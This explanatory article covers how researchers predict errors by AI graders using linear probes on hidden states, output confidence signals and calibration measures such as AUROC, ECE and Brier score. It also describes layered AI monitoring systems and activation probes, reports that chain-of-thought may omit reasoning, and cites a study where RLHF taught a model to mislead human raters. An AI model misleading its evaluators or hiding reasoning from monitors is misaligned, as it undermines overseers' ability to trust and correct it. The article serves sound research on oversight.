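# Predicting when an automated grader is wrong from its internal state

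## Automated graders, hidden states and probes

An automated grader is an AI model that judges the output of another AI system. It might pick the better of two answers, score an essay out of ten, or accept or reject a piece of code. Two of the main uses, described in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), are ranking models for release decisions and supplying the reward signal that newer models train on. The grader's final output on a case is called its verdict.

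Researchers who study error prediction look for a number, computed for each verdict, that tends to be higher when the verdict is wrong. This error score can come from the grader's output, such as its stated confidence, or from the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. An organisation could use a good error score to withhold doubtful verdicts, pass them to a person, or set a cut-off that keeps the error rate among the remaining verdicts under a chosen limit.

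### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades according to a written instruction, sometimes after extra training for the job. One common test is MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations. The judge reads a user's question and two chatbots' answers, then names the better answer. Radharapu and colleagues have some judges name a winner outright, while others score each answer and the answer with the higher score wins. A few judges choose from a five-step scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

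A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a numerical score. OpenAI used one in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human labellers ranked sample answers, OpenAI fitted the reward model to the rankings, and a training algorithm then adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads most of those scores, so a wrong one can shape the next version of a model without anyone noticing. Developers also use LLM judges to provide rewards, and the same model can be a judge in one project and a reward model in another.

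A monitor watches an AI system at work and flags behaviour that needs a closer look. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) gives mistakes and unauthorised actions as examples of what monitoring can detect, and notes that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. OpenAI runs a layered system of this sort over its own internal traffic. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer is a set of classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. In effect, a monitor answers yes or no to whether a case goes further, and it can fail by raising a false alarm or by letting something harmful through.

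Checking every verdict by hand would remove the reason for using an automated grader. One dataset that Radharapu and colleagues use has about 12,700 pairs of answers. At two minutes a pair, one person would need about 420 hours to check one verdict per pair, and a grader that supplies training rewards can produce far more than 12,700 verdicts.

Random spot checks are easy to run and give a fair estimate of the error rate, but they find few of the errors. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong and the staff have time to check 1,000. With a random sample, they would find about 100 errors. With an error score that ranked every wrong verdict above every right one, they would find all 1,000. Real scores fall somewhere in between, and their practical value depends on how many more than 100 errors they help the staff find.

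### One judgment, from prompt to verdict

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of pairwise judging simple enough to trace through the model. The prompt labels two texts Choice 1 and Choice 2, and the model must pick the one that is better in some respect, such as coherence.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that Maiya and colleagues tested, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each of which revises the vector at every position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, and its numbers are also called activations. Each position can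 draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt, including both texts and the question. This makes the last position the natural place to read the hidden state.

After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Maiya and colleagues compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". If the model puts 0.60 on "1" and 0.30 on "2", the verdict is Choice 1. The gap between those probabilities is an output signal, a sign of uncertainty that comes with the answer. The gap is also affected by position bias, the tendency of a model to favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Maiya and colleagues therefore run each comparison twice, with the texts swapped, and average the probabilities, which assumes that the bias is consistent.

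Many current judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Because the model takes in each token it generates as further input, the hidden state at the last token can draw on the prompt, the reasoning and the verdict. Radharapu and colleagues read this hidden state. They also instruct the judge to express its uncertainty in words before the verdict, so hedging in the text can affect the hidden state. Part of their signal may therefore be invisible in the output, while a careful reader could have found the rest in the text.

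Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. If models used as graders develop in the same way, their written reasoning will omit more of what led to the verdict.

Hidden states have the opposite drawback, in that people can't read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) tries to translate them by training one language model to describe a hidden-state vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, though they do become more informative as training goes on. A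 probe is much more modest and extracts only a single number from the hidden state.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual kind is linear:

p(wrong) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state for one verdict and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5.

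Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (1.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the probe has w = (0.8, 1.0, −2.0) and b = −0.4. Then w·h = 0.96 − 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.14. Adding b gives −0.54, so p(wrong) is about 0.37. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each hidden state lies along it. A linear probe can work only to the extent that the hidden states for right and wrong verdicts separate along some direction.

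To fit w and b, researchers run the grader on many cases and store a hidden state for each verdict, along with a label for whether the verdict was wrong. They get the label by comparing the verdict with a reference, such as a human judgment or a test result. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Maiya and colleagues, who trace supervised linear probes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, fit theirs this way. Radharapu and colleagues instead use linear regression, without the sigmoid, to predict the probability that the verdict is right, which is one minus p(wrong).

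If one position is enough, hidden states take little space to store. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes. Some competing methods use the hidden states of every token at every layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B and a text of 1,000 tokens take roughly 260 megabytes per verdict. Collecting enough labels is harder than storing the states. If a grader is right nine times in ten, 5,000 labelled verdicts contain only 500 errors for the probe to learn from.

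Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best. Radharapu and colleagues choose it by performance on validation data (cases held out of the fitting), and they got the best-calibrated estimates from middle layers. Maiya and colleagues read the hidden state after the last layer by default.

Held-out data matters even more here than in most of statistics because hidden states have so many dimensions. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and an offset can reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 points, barring coincidences in how the points are arranged. A probe of that size could perfectly fit 4,000 verdicts labelled "right" or "wrong" by coin flip. Success on a training set that small is therefore no evidence that the probe can predict the grader's errors. A sound experiment fits the probe on one set of cases, chooses the layer on a second, and reports results on a third that was used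 for neither.

What a probe measures depends on its labels. Maiya and colleagues train theirs to predict which of two texts human raters preferred, so it gives a second opinion on the texts rather than a direct estimate of whether the grader's verdict is wrong. Other probes are used to detect misuse. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic applies probes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while Google DeepMind applies them to offensive hacking. Anthropic's probes use all layers and cover both the request and the reply, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and cover only the input. Even if a probe is excellent at recognising requests for help with a weapon, that tells us little about whether another probe can recognise a mistaken verdict.

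### Ranking and calibration

Error scores can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is how well they rank wrong verdicts above right ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

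A probe is well calibrated if its predicted chances of error match how often the grader is wrong. For example, of the verdicts to which the probe gives a 20% chance of error, about 20% are wrong.

For example, a grader might give ten verdicts, three of them wrong. Probe A scores each wrong verdict 0.06 and each right verdict 0.02. The wrong verdict has the higher score in all 21 (3 × 7) pairs of a wrong verdict and a right one, so AUROC is 1. But as probabilities of error, the scores are far too low, averaging 3.2% when the true error rate is 30%. Probe B scores all ten verdicts 0.30, which matches the error rate exactly. But every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the scores don't help a person decide which verdict to check first.

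Two common measures put a number on such failures. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of verdicts, pᵢ is the score of verdict i, and yᵢ is 1 if that verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by score, takes the gap between the observed error rate and the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of verdicts in each bin:

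ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |error rate in bin m − average score in bin m|

Lower is better for both.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Score given to the 3 wrong verdicts | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Score given to the 7 right verdicts | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE, bins 0.1 wide | 0.268 | 0 |
| ECE, bins 0.05 wide | 0.296 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.265 | 0.210 |

The ECE of Probe A changes when the bins get narrower, although the scores stay the same. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the cases by score, keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and scores, and subtract the lowest value the total reaches from the highest. Their version gives more weight to verdicts that the probe rates as very likely to be right, since those are the ones a user would keep.

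Probe B has the better Brier score despite being useless for choosing cases, because the Brier score combines both properties. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting verdicts into groups with different error rates, plus a term that depends only on the overall error rate. This gives 0.265 − 0.210 + 0.210 = 0.265 for Probe A and 0 − 0 + 0.210 = 0.210 for Probe B. A good Brier score alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe can find errors.

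Probe A's defect is also easier to fix than Probe B's. With some labelled verdicts, a user can work out that a score of 0.06 from Probe A means "almost certainly wrong" and convert the scores accordingly. Any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. No conversion can improve Probe B's ranking, because it gives every verdict the same score. Ranking matters most for choosing which verdicts a person should check. Calibration matters for deciding how many to check, or whether the chance of an error justifies a review.

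Radharapu and colleagues report a probe similar to Probe B. They compared four methods on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, using a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their probe had the lowest ECE of the four but an AUROC of only 0.52.

### Who can read a hidden state

Probing requires access to the grader's activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen on their own machines can save its hidden states. Customers who use a closed model through an API receive only text and sometimes token probabilities, so they have to work with output signals. Radharapu and colleagues list the access requirement as a limitation of their method, along with the need for labelled verdicts. They add that a probe is specific to one model. Further training can change the grader's hidden states, and the probe may then need retraining.

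Companies that build closed models can read those models' internal states. Lindsey writes that Anthropic sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because it is concerned that outputs and written reasoning will become less informative. According to a Chinese commentary on the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), Anthropic does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to be the main line of defence, although they can catch problems that output monitoring misses.

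## What it means for a verdict to be wrong

A probe trained to predict errors learns whatever rule was used to label its training verdicts right or wrong. A verdict may count as wrong if it differs from one person's label or from the majority view of several experts, if an objective test contradicts it, or if it changes when the grader sees the same case presented differently. The same verdict can be wrong under one of these rules and correct under another.

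### Four kinds of reference

One person's label is the cheapest reference to collect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates computed from such labels measure how well the grader agrees with the annotator, which may differ from how often it is correct. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and an LLM judge labelled whether a chatbot had held its position or given in. On 30 items, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge and an annotator disagree on a task like this, the annotator may have made a mistake, or the case may have no clear answer.

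A majority vote of experts reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it gives the same label to a case that split the experts 51 to 49 and a case on which they all agreed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats the human label as the truth, assuming that people don't disagree or that some protocol has already resolved their disagreements.

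Researchers can check a grader's verdict on code by running tests. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) counts a program as correct if it passes all its tests. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) notes that a buggy program can pass a weak test suite, and that a benchmark's official solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the task. If a grader rejects a buggy program that passes every test, researchers who rely on the tests will count its correct verdict as wrong.

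Instability is an attractive target for a probe because researchers can measure it without human labels. They can swap the order of two answers, reword them or ask again, and see whether the verdict changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often score one answer higher and then prefer the other in a direct comparison.

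If only two verdicts are possible and one of them is correct, a grader that changes its verdict on a case must have been wrong once. Getting the same verdict twice doesn't show that the grader was right, because it may have repeated a mistake. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a judge robust on a case only if both of its verdicts match the reference.

### Right verdicts on wrong programs

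Whether a verdict is correct is a separate question from whether the answer under review is correct. Jin and Chen gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a good and a buggy version of each program in HumanEval, a set of 164 coding tasks. They asked for a plain yes or no on whether the code met the requirement. Their published error rates imply these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good program | 121 (right verdict) | 43 (wrong verdict) |
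| Bad program | 4 (wrong verdict) | 160 (right verdict) |

Rejecting a bad program is a correct verdict. Half of the 328 programs are bad, and the grader correctly rejected 160 of them. Only 47 of its verdicts are wrong, and 43 of those are rejections of good programs.

A score that predicts whether a program is bad can do worse than chance at predicting whether the grader's verdict is wrong. A perfect detector of bad programs would score every bad program 1 and every good program 0. Used as an error score for GPT-4o's verdicts, it would have an AUROC of 0.26, because it would rank the 160 correct rejections above the 43 mistaken ones. Taking the verdict into account fixes this. The chance of a verdict error is the chance that the program is bad if the grader accepted it, and the chance that the program is good if the grader rejected it.

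Verdict labels also go out of date more easily than labels for program correctness. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its decision and propose a fix as well, it rejected 120 of the good programs and accepted none of the bad ones. The programs hadn't changed, so their correctness labels would still hold, but anyone training a probe on verdict errors would have to collect the labels again.

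Knowing how often each kind of error occurs is much easier than knowing where the errors are. Lee and colleagues use two rates: sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects. In the table these are 73.8% and 97.6%. GPT-4o accepted only 38.1% of the programs, although 50% were good, and a standard formula corrects the estimate:

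true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.357 / 0.713 = 0.50

The match is exact because the rates come from the same 328 programs. The formula corrects the average, but it can't identify any of the 47 wrong verdicts.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A grader's verdict can be uncertain because the grader lacks knowledge that an expert has, or because experts disagree. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Expert labels can reduce only the epistemic kind.

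Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two without looking inside the judge. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide on a case, for example 50% yes and 50% no. A regression fitted to existing labels then estimates how many expert labels that prediction is worth. Lail adds this number to the count of real labels for the case to get the total evidence, and uses a Dirichlet distribution to represent which expert splits remain plausible. The uncertainty then divides into two parts:

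H(m) = E[H(p)] + I

Here p is the true but unknown split among experts, and m is the current best estimate of it. H is entropy, which for two labels runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit for an even split. The left side is the total uncertainty about the next expert's label. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among experts, and I is how much one more label is expected to reveal about the split.

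Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two cases, and each prediction carries the weight of five labels. No expert has labeled the first case. On the second, 96 experts have split 48 to 48. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, so it ranks them equally. But I is 0.130 bits for the first case and 0.007 for the second, so another label is expected to give about 18 times as much information on the first. The second case may still need someone to decide which reading of the rules should apply, which another label wouldn't resolve.

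Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions were more informative than others. The rolls stood in for expert labels, so a fair die represented a divided pool of experts. The method's estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with the error in the estimated split. Its estimate of ignorance had correlations of 0.08 and 0.66 with these, respectively. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It averaged 90.9 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions held no information, and 14.8 for those with the most informative descriptions, where its predictions were almost perfect.

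The second test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method between zero and ten labels per pair and chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. To measure error, he added up the gaps between the estimated and actual shares of each label. Choosing pairs by ignorance reduced the error by 15.0, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty and 8.3 when choosing at random.

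That is 83% more than total uncertainty removed, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, a statistical tie. The regression gave the judge about the same weight on every pair, so on real data the experiment mostly tested the value of counting labels. The version Lail had planned as the main comparison removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. Separating ignorance from disagreement is sound in theory, but it is still unclear whether a judge's own ignorance can be estimated well enough to beat a simple count of labels.

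### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose one rater calls a comment toxic and another doesn't. Any verdict the grader gives is wrong by one of their labels. If the whole pool of raters is evenly split on such comments, no grader can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than half the time on average.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that two raters can disagree about whether a text is toxic for several reasons. One may have been careless, or the two may understand toxicity differently. They may also agree that both labels are reasonable and differ only because the form made them choose one. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every label they find reasonable, which removes the disagreement in this last case. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that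 scored best on the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen with their method.

A majority of raters can also be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On one question-answering task, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If three raters made such mistakes independently, their majority would accept a wrong answer 37% of the time before training and 72% after it, because voting makes errors more common when each rater is usually wrong. A grader that correctly rejected such an answer would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the majority, and a probe trained on those marks would learn to flag the grader's verdicts in cases where it was right and the people were wrong.

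Replacing the raters with a panel of models doesn't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for short advertisements with a limit of 100. A human expert preferred the second of two sets, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second set. The explanation from o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, while the one from o3-mini matched none and cited the emoji and clear labels instead. Both verdicts count as correct, so training a probe on verdict errors would not teach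 it to distinguish them, even though a judge that relies on emoji could fail badly on the next case.

A coherent explanation does not show that a verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of its explanations for wrong verdicts, and the correct verdict from only 2%.

### Cherry-pick Override

Some instructions let a judge decline to take sides. In AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, a judge can answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies cases where the dataset labels the evidence as conflicting but the judge picks a side. One such claim is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes"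 with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel picked a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7%), and four newer judges did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. These rates came from a prompt that explained the "conflicting" label in detail, told judges not to reduce it to "refutes" and gave three worked examples. When Xu described each label in only a few words, the four judges' rates rose to 59–64%. The panel also picked a side on 6 of 35 claims with insufficient evidence.

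Xu then asked each judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, and requested a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. (The other two judges failed validity checks that Xu had set in advance.) So these two judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly, though they may not have taken it into account in their verdicts.

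Confidence was little help in finding these errors. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it correctly did so. A cut-off of 0.90 would have missed 16 of the 28 errors.

People might not call all of these verdicts wrong. Two reviewers applied the same written rules to 20 claims and gave the same label to only 10. One marked three claims as conflicting, and the other marked two different ones. Xu therefore treats every rate as relative to the dataset's labels. Picking a side on a claim labeled conflicting is an error under AVeriTeC's rules, but the same answer could be acceptable on a form with no "conflicting" option.

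### Reading a reported AUROC

When the reference is a single human label, AUROC measures how well a score predicts disagreement with that annotator. Random labeling mistakes lower AUROC. Suppose a grader makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and the annotator mislabels a random 10% of cases. About 180 verdicts will then look wrong, but about 90 of those will be right. Even a score that perfectly separated the true errors from the correct verdicts would get an AUROC of only 0.74. Systematic mistakes can raise AUROC, because a probe can learn to predict them.

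When the reference is a majority vote, a good AUROC may come largely from spotting contested cases. Suppose experts are unanimous on half the cases and split 60 to 40 on the rest, and the grader always gives the answer most experts favour. If three randomly chosen experts vote on each case, their majority will sometimes differ from the grader on the contested half. A score that only marks whether a case is contested would predict these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.80. But because the grader already agrees with most experts, sending the flagged cases to more experts would take up their time without correcting any verdicts.

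When an objective test decides what is correct, the first thing to check is whether the AUROC measures how well a probe predicts errors in the verdict or errors in the answer. For one model that judged its own code, Campos and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that predicted whether the program was correct and 0.70 for one that predicted whether the verdict was correct. Even the 0.70 covers only faults that the tests can detect.

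When the target is instability, AUROC measures how well a score predicts flips, and a verdict that is wrong both times counts the same as one that is right both times. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) swapped the two answers in each of 1,850 pairs given to JEV, a commercial judge, and its choice flipped on 95. A score that perfectly separated those 95 pairs from the rest would have an AUROC of 1 and could still miss every stable error. A grader that always chose the longer answer, for instance, would never flip, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was better.

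## Training a probe to predict verdict errors

A probe is worth training only if it predicts errors better than output signals, which don't require access to hidden states and often need no labels. *Jagged Judges* (2026) lists three that people use with LLM judges: the probability of the verdict token, the judge's stated confidence, and how often the judge repeats its verdict when it grades the same case again.

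### Output signals

The probability of the verdict token is a by-product of generating the verdict. For a judge that answers yes or no, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use

p(YES) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

"Yes" and "yes" can be separate tokens, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the variants. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.60 and the no tokens 0.20, p(YES) is 0.75. The judge's verdict is yes, and the error score is 0.25.

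This signal depends heavily on when the judge commits to a verdict. Some evaluation software saves money by reading the first token's probabilities without generating any text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On such pairs, a forced choice from the first token mostly returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. Swapping the answers flipped the forced choice on 89.7% of 924 pairs, compared with 47.5% for the verdict the judge reached after writing.

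Waiting until the judge has written its reasoning causes a different problem, because a high probability on the verdict token is then almost no evidence that the verdict is right. Xu had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write its reasoning before its verdict on AVeriTeC claims. Over 279 responses, the verdict token had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the judge picked a side on a claim labelled conflicting, the word "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. The reasoning had already reached a conclusion, and the verdict token only repeated it.

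Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that three Qwen3.5 judges tended to give their answer tokens higher probabilities when they were wrong, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49.

A judge can state its confidence by giving a number from 0 to 100 with its verdict. This works with any model that returns text and adds only a few tokens, but the number is usually too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a minimal prompt, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

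Radharapu and colleagues asked four Llama-based judges for a score from 0 to 100, with and without an instruction to express any doubt in their reasoning. The instruction improved calibration for three of the four. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, for example, the Kuiper statistic fell from 0.203 to 0.143.

To measure agreement among repeated samples, the judge grades the same case several times with some randomness in its choice of words. If it picks answer A in eight of ten runs, the confidence in A is 0.8. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and agreement can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores correlated less with human ratings than Qwen's did. Another variant needs only two runs, one with each order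 of the two answers, and computes the entropy of the combined result.

| Output signal | What it requires | Extra cost per verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Close to 1 after written reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Usually too high |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text only | Nine more runs | Misses repeated mistakes |

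It's hard to say which of the three is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared versions of them in a test where GPT-4.1-mini answered 50 hard science questions rather than grading answers. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, while stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. All the differences were within the margin of error for so few questions, and none of the signals was reliable enough to use alone.

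### How Radharapu and colleagues train their probe

The most detailed recipe for a probe on verdict errors comes from Radharapu and colleagues. They train one probe for each judge:

1. They draw 4,000 pairs of answers from the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) dataset. Half come from PPE Preference, where a human chose the better answer. The other half come from PPE Correctness, where one answer is right and the other wrong on a test of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding or instruction following.
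2. The judge writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The prompt tells it to express any uncertainty in the reasoning.
3. Each verdict gets the label 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
4. They save the hidden state at the last token.
5. They fit a single linear layer to predict the label from the hidden state, making ten passes through the data.
6. They repeat this at several layers and keep one that does well on validation data. This was layer 8 for GPT-OSS 20B, layer 16 for the 8B and 32B judges and Llama Scout, and layer 32 for the 70B judges.
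7. In use, they cut off predictions below 0 or above 1 and treat the result as the probability that the verdict is right.

The fitting step minimises the Brier score. Suppose that verdicts with a certain hidden state are right with probability q, and the probe predicts p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the probe, so the best prediction is p = q, the true probability. A linear probe can't match q for every hidden state, but the loss pushes it towards calibrated probabilities.

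Radharapu and colleagues test on about 10,000 other PPE pairs and average the results over three different splits of the data.

The experiments used eight judges. Six are dense models, which use all their weights for every token: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, and a J1 version of each, which has extra training for judging. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS 20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The baselines were stated confidence and two versions of agreement across ten samples, with the number of samples and the amount of randomness tuned for the best results.

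### Calibration on familiar and new benchmarks

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over the six dense judges. In the vote column, the verdict is the most common of ten, and the confidence is its share of the votes. The accuracies are also averages, and the one for PPE Correctness weights its five parts equally.

| Benchmark | Judge accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten-sample vote | Probe |
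|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 68% | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE Preference | 64% | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 66% | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 88% | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

On PPE, the source of the training data, the probe's predictions were off by about 4 to 7 percentage points, while the other two methods were off by 13 to 17. The exceptions were the two Qwen judges on PPE Preference, where voting did slightly better. Llama Scout showed much the same pattern as the dense judges. With GPT-OSS 20B, voting had a lower ECE than the probe on every benchmark except PPE Preference, though the probe had the better Kuiper statistic on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench.

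The probe also needs about a tenth of the computing that voting does, because the judge writes its reasoning once instead of ten times. It saves no computing over stated confidence, which also takes one run, and someone has to supply the 4,000 labels.

The training data did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult problems, and the probe gave all six dense judges their best calibration on it. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, many of them easier chat examples, and the probe had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all six judges on this benchmark.

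Radharapu and colleagues attribute the probe's worse result on RewardBench to its caution. It assigns moderate probabilities, while judges tend to state high confidence regardless of the case, which works well on a benchmark where they are nearly always right. For example, the Llama 70B judge is right on 89% of RewardBench and 64% of JudgeBench. If it stated 90% confidence every time, its ECE would be 0.01 on RewardBench and 0.26 on JudgeBench, although its confidence would be equally uninformative on both.

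The same argument also weakens the good result on JudgeBench. The Llama 70B judge was right on about 66% of PPE, the training data, and about as often on JudgeBench. A probe that always predicted 0.66 would therefore have an ECE of about 0.02 on JudgeBench, lower than the real probe's 0.077, so good calibration there is weak evidence that the probe can recognise errors on new material. RewardBench is a harder test, because the constant prediction would have an ECE of about 0.23 there, compared with 0.067 for the real probe. The probe did learn something that carried over to RewardBench, since its predictions rose on easier cases, but they did not rise enough.

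A comparison of training losses supports this reading. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the Llama 70B probe had an ECE of 0.065 on RewardBench and 0.218 on JudgeBench. With the Brier loss, the figures were 0.120 and 0.062. Both losses have the same ideal solution, so the difference comes from how they handle an imperfect fit. Neither loss produced a probe that was well calibrated on both benchmarks, and users can't tell which to choose unless they know how often the judge is right on new material. The Brier-loss ECE on RewardBench is also nearly twice the 0.067 in the main results, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in ECE.

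### Finding the errors

Someone who relies only on the most confident verdicts needs those verdicts to be highly accurate. Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with stated confidence at a range of cut-offs. The probe's most confident verdicts were right more often than those with the highest stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. They argue that this trade-off suits medical, legal and financial uses, where trusting a wrong verdict is especially harmful.

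The comparison slightly favors the probe. If two scores rank verdicts equally well but one keeps fewer at a given cut-off, the verdicts it keeps will usually be more accurate. Keeping the same number of verdicts under each method would show whether the probe ranks them better.

The probe had little advantage in AUROC, which compares rankings directly. Radharapu and colleagues report AUROC on JudgeBench for seven of the judges. The probe's scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and averaged 0.616, compared with 0.604 for stated confidence, 0.607 for semantic entropy (which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning), and 0.525 for the probability of the generated tokens. The probe scored highest for five of the seven judges, often by a small margin.

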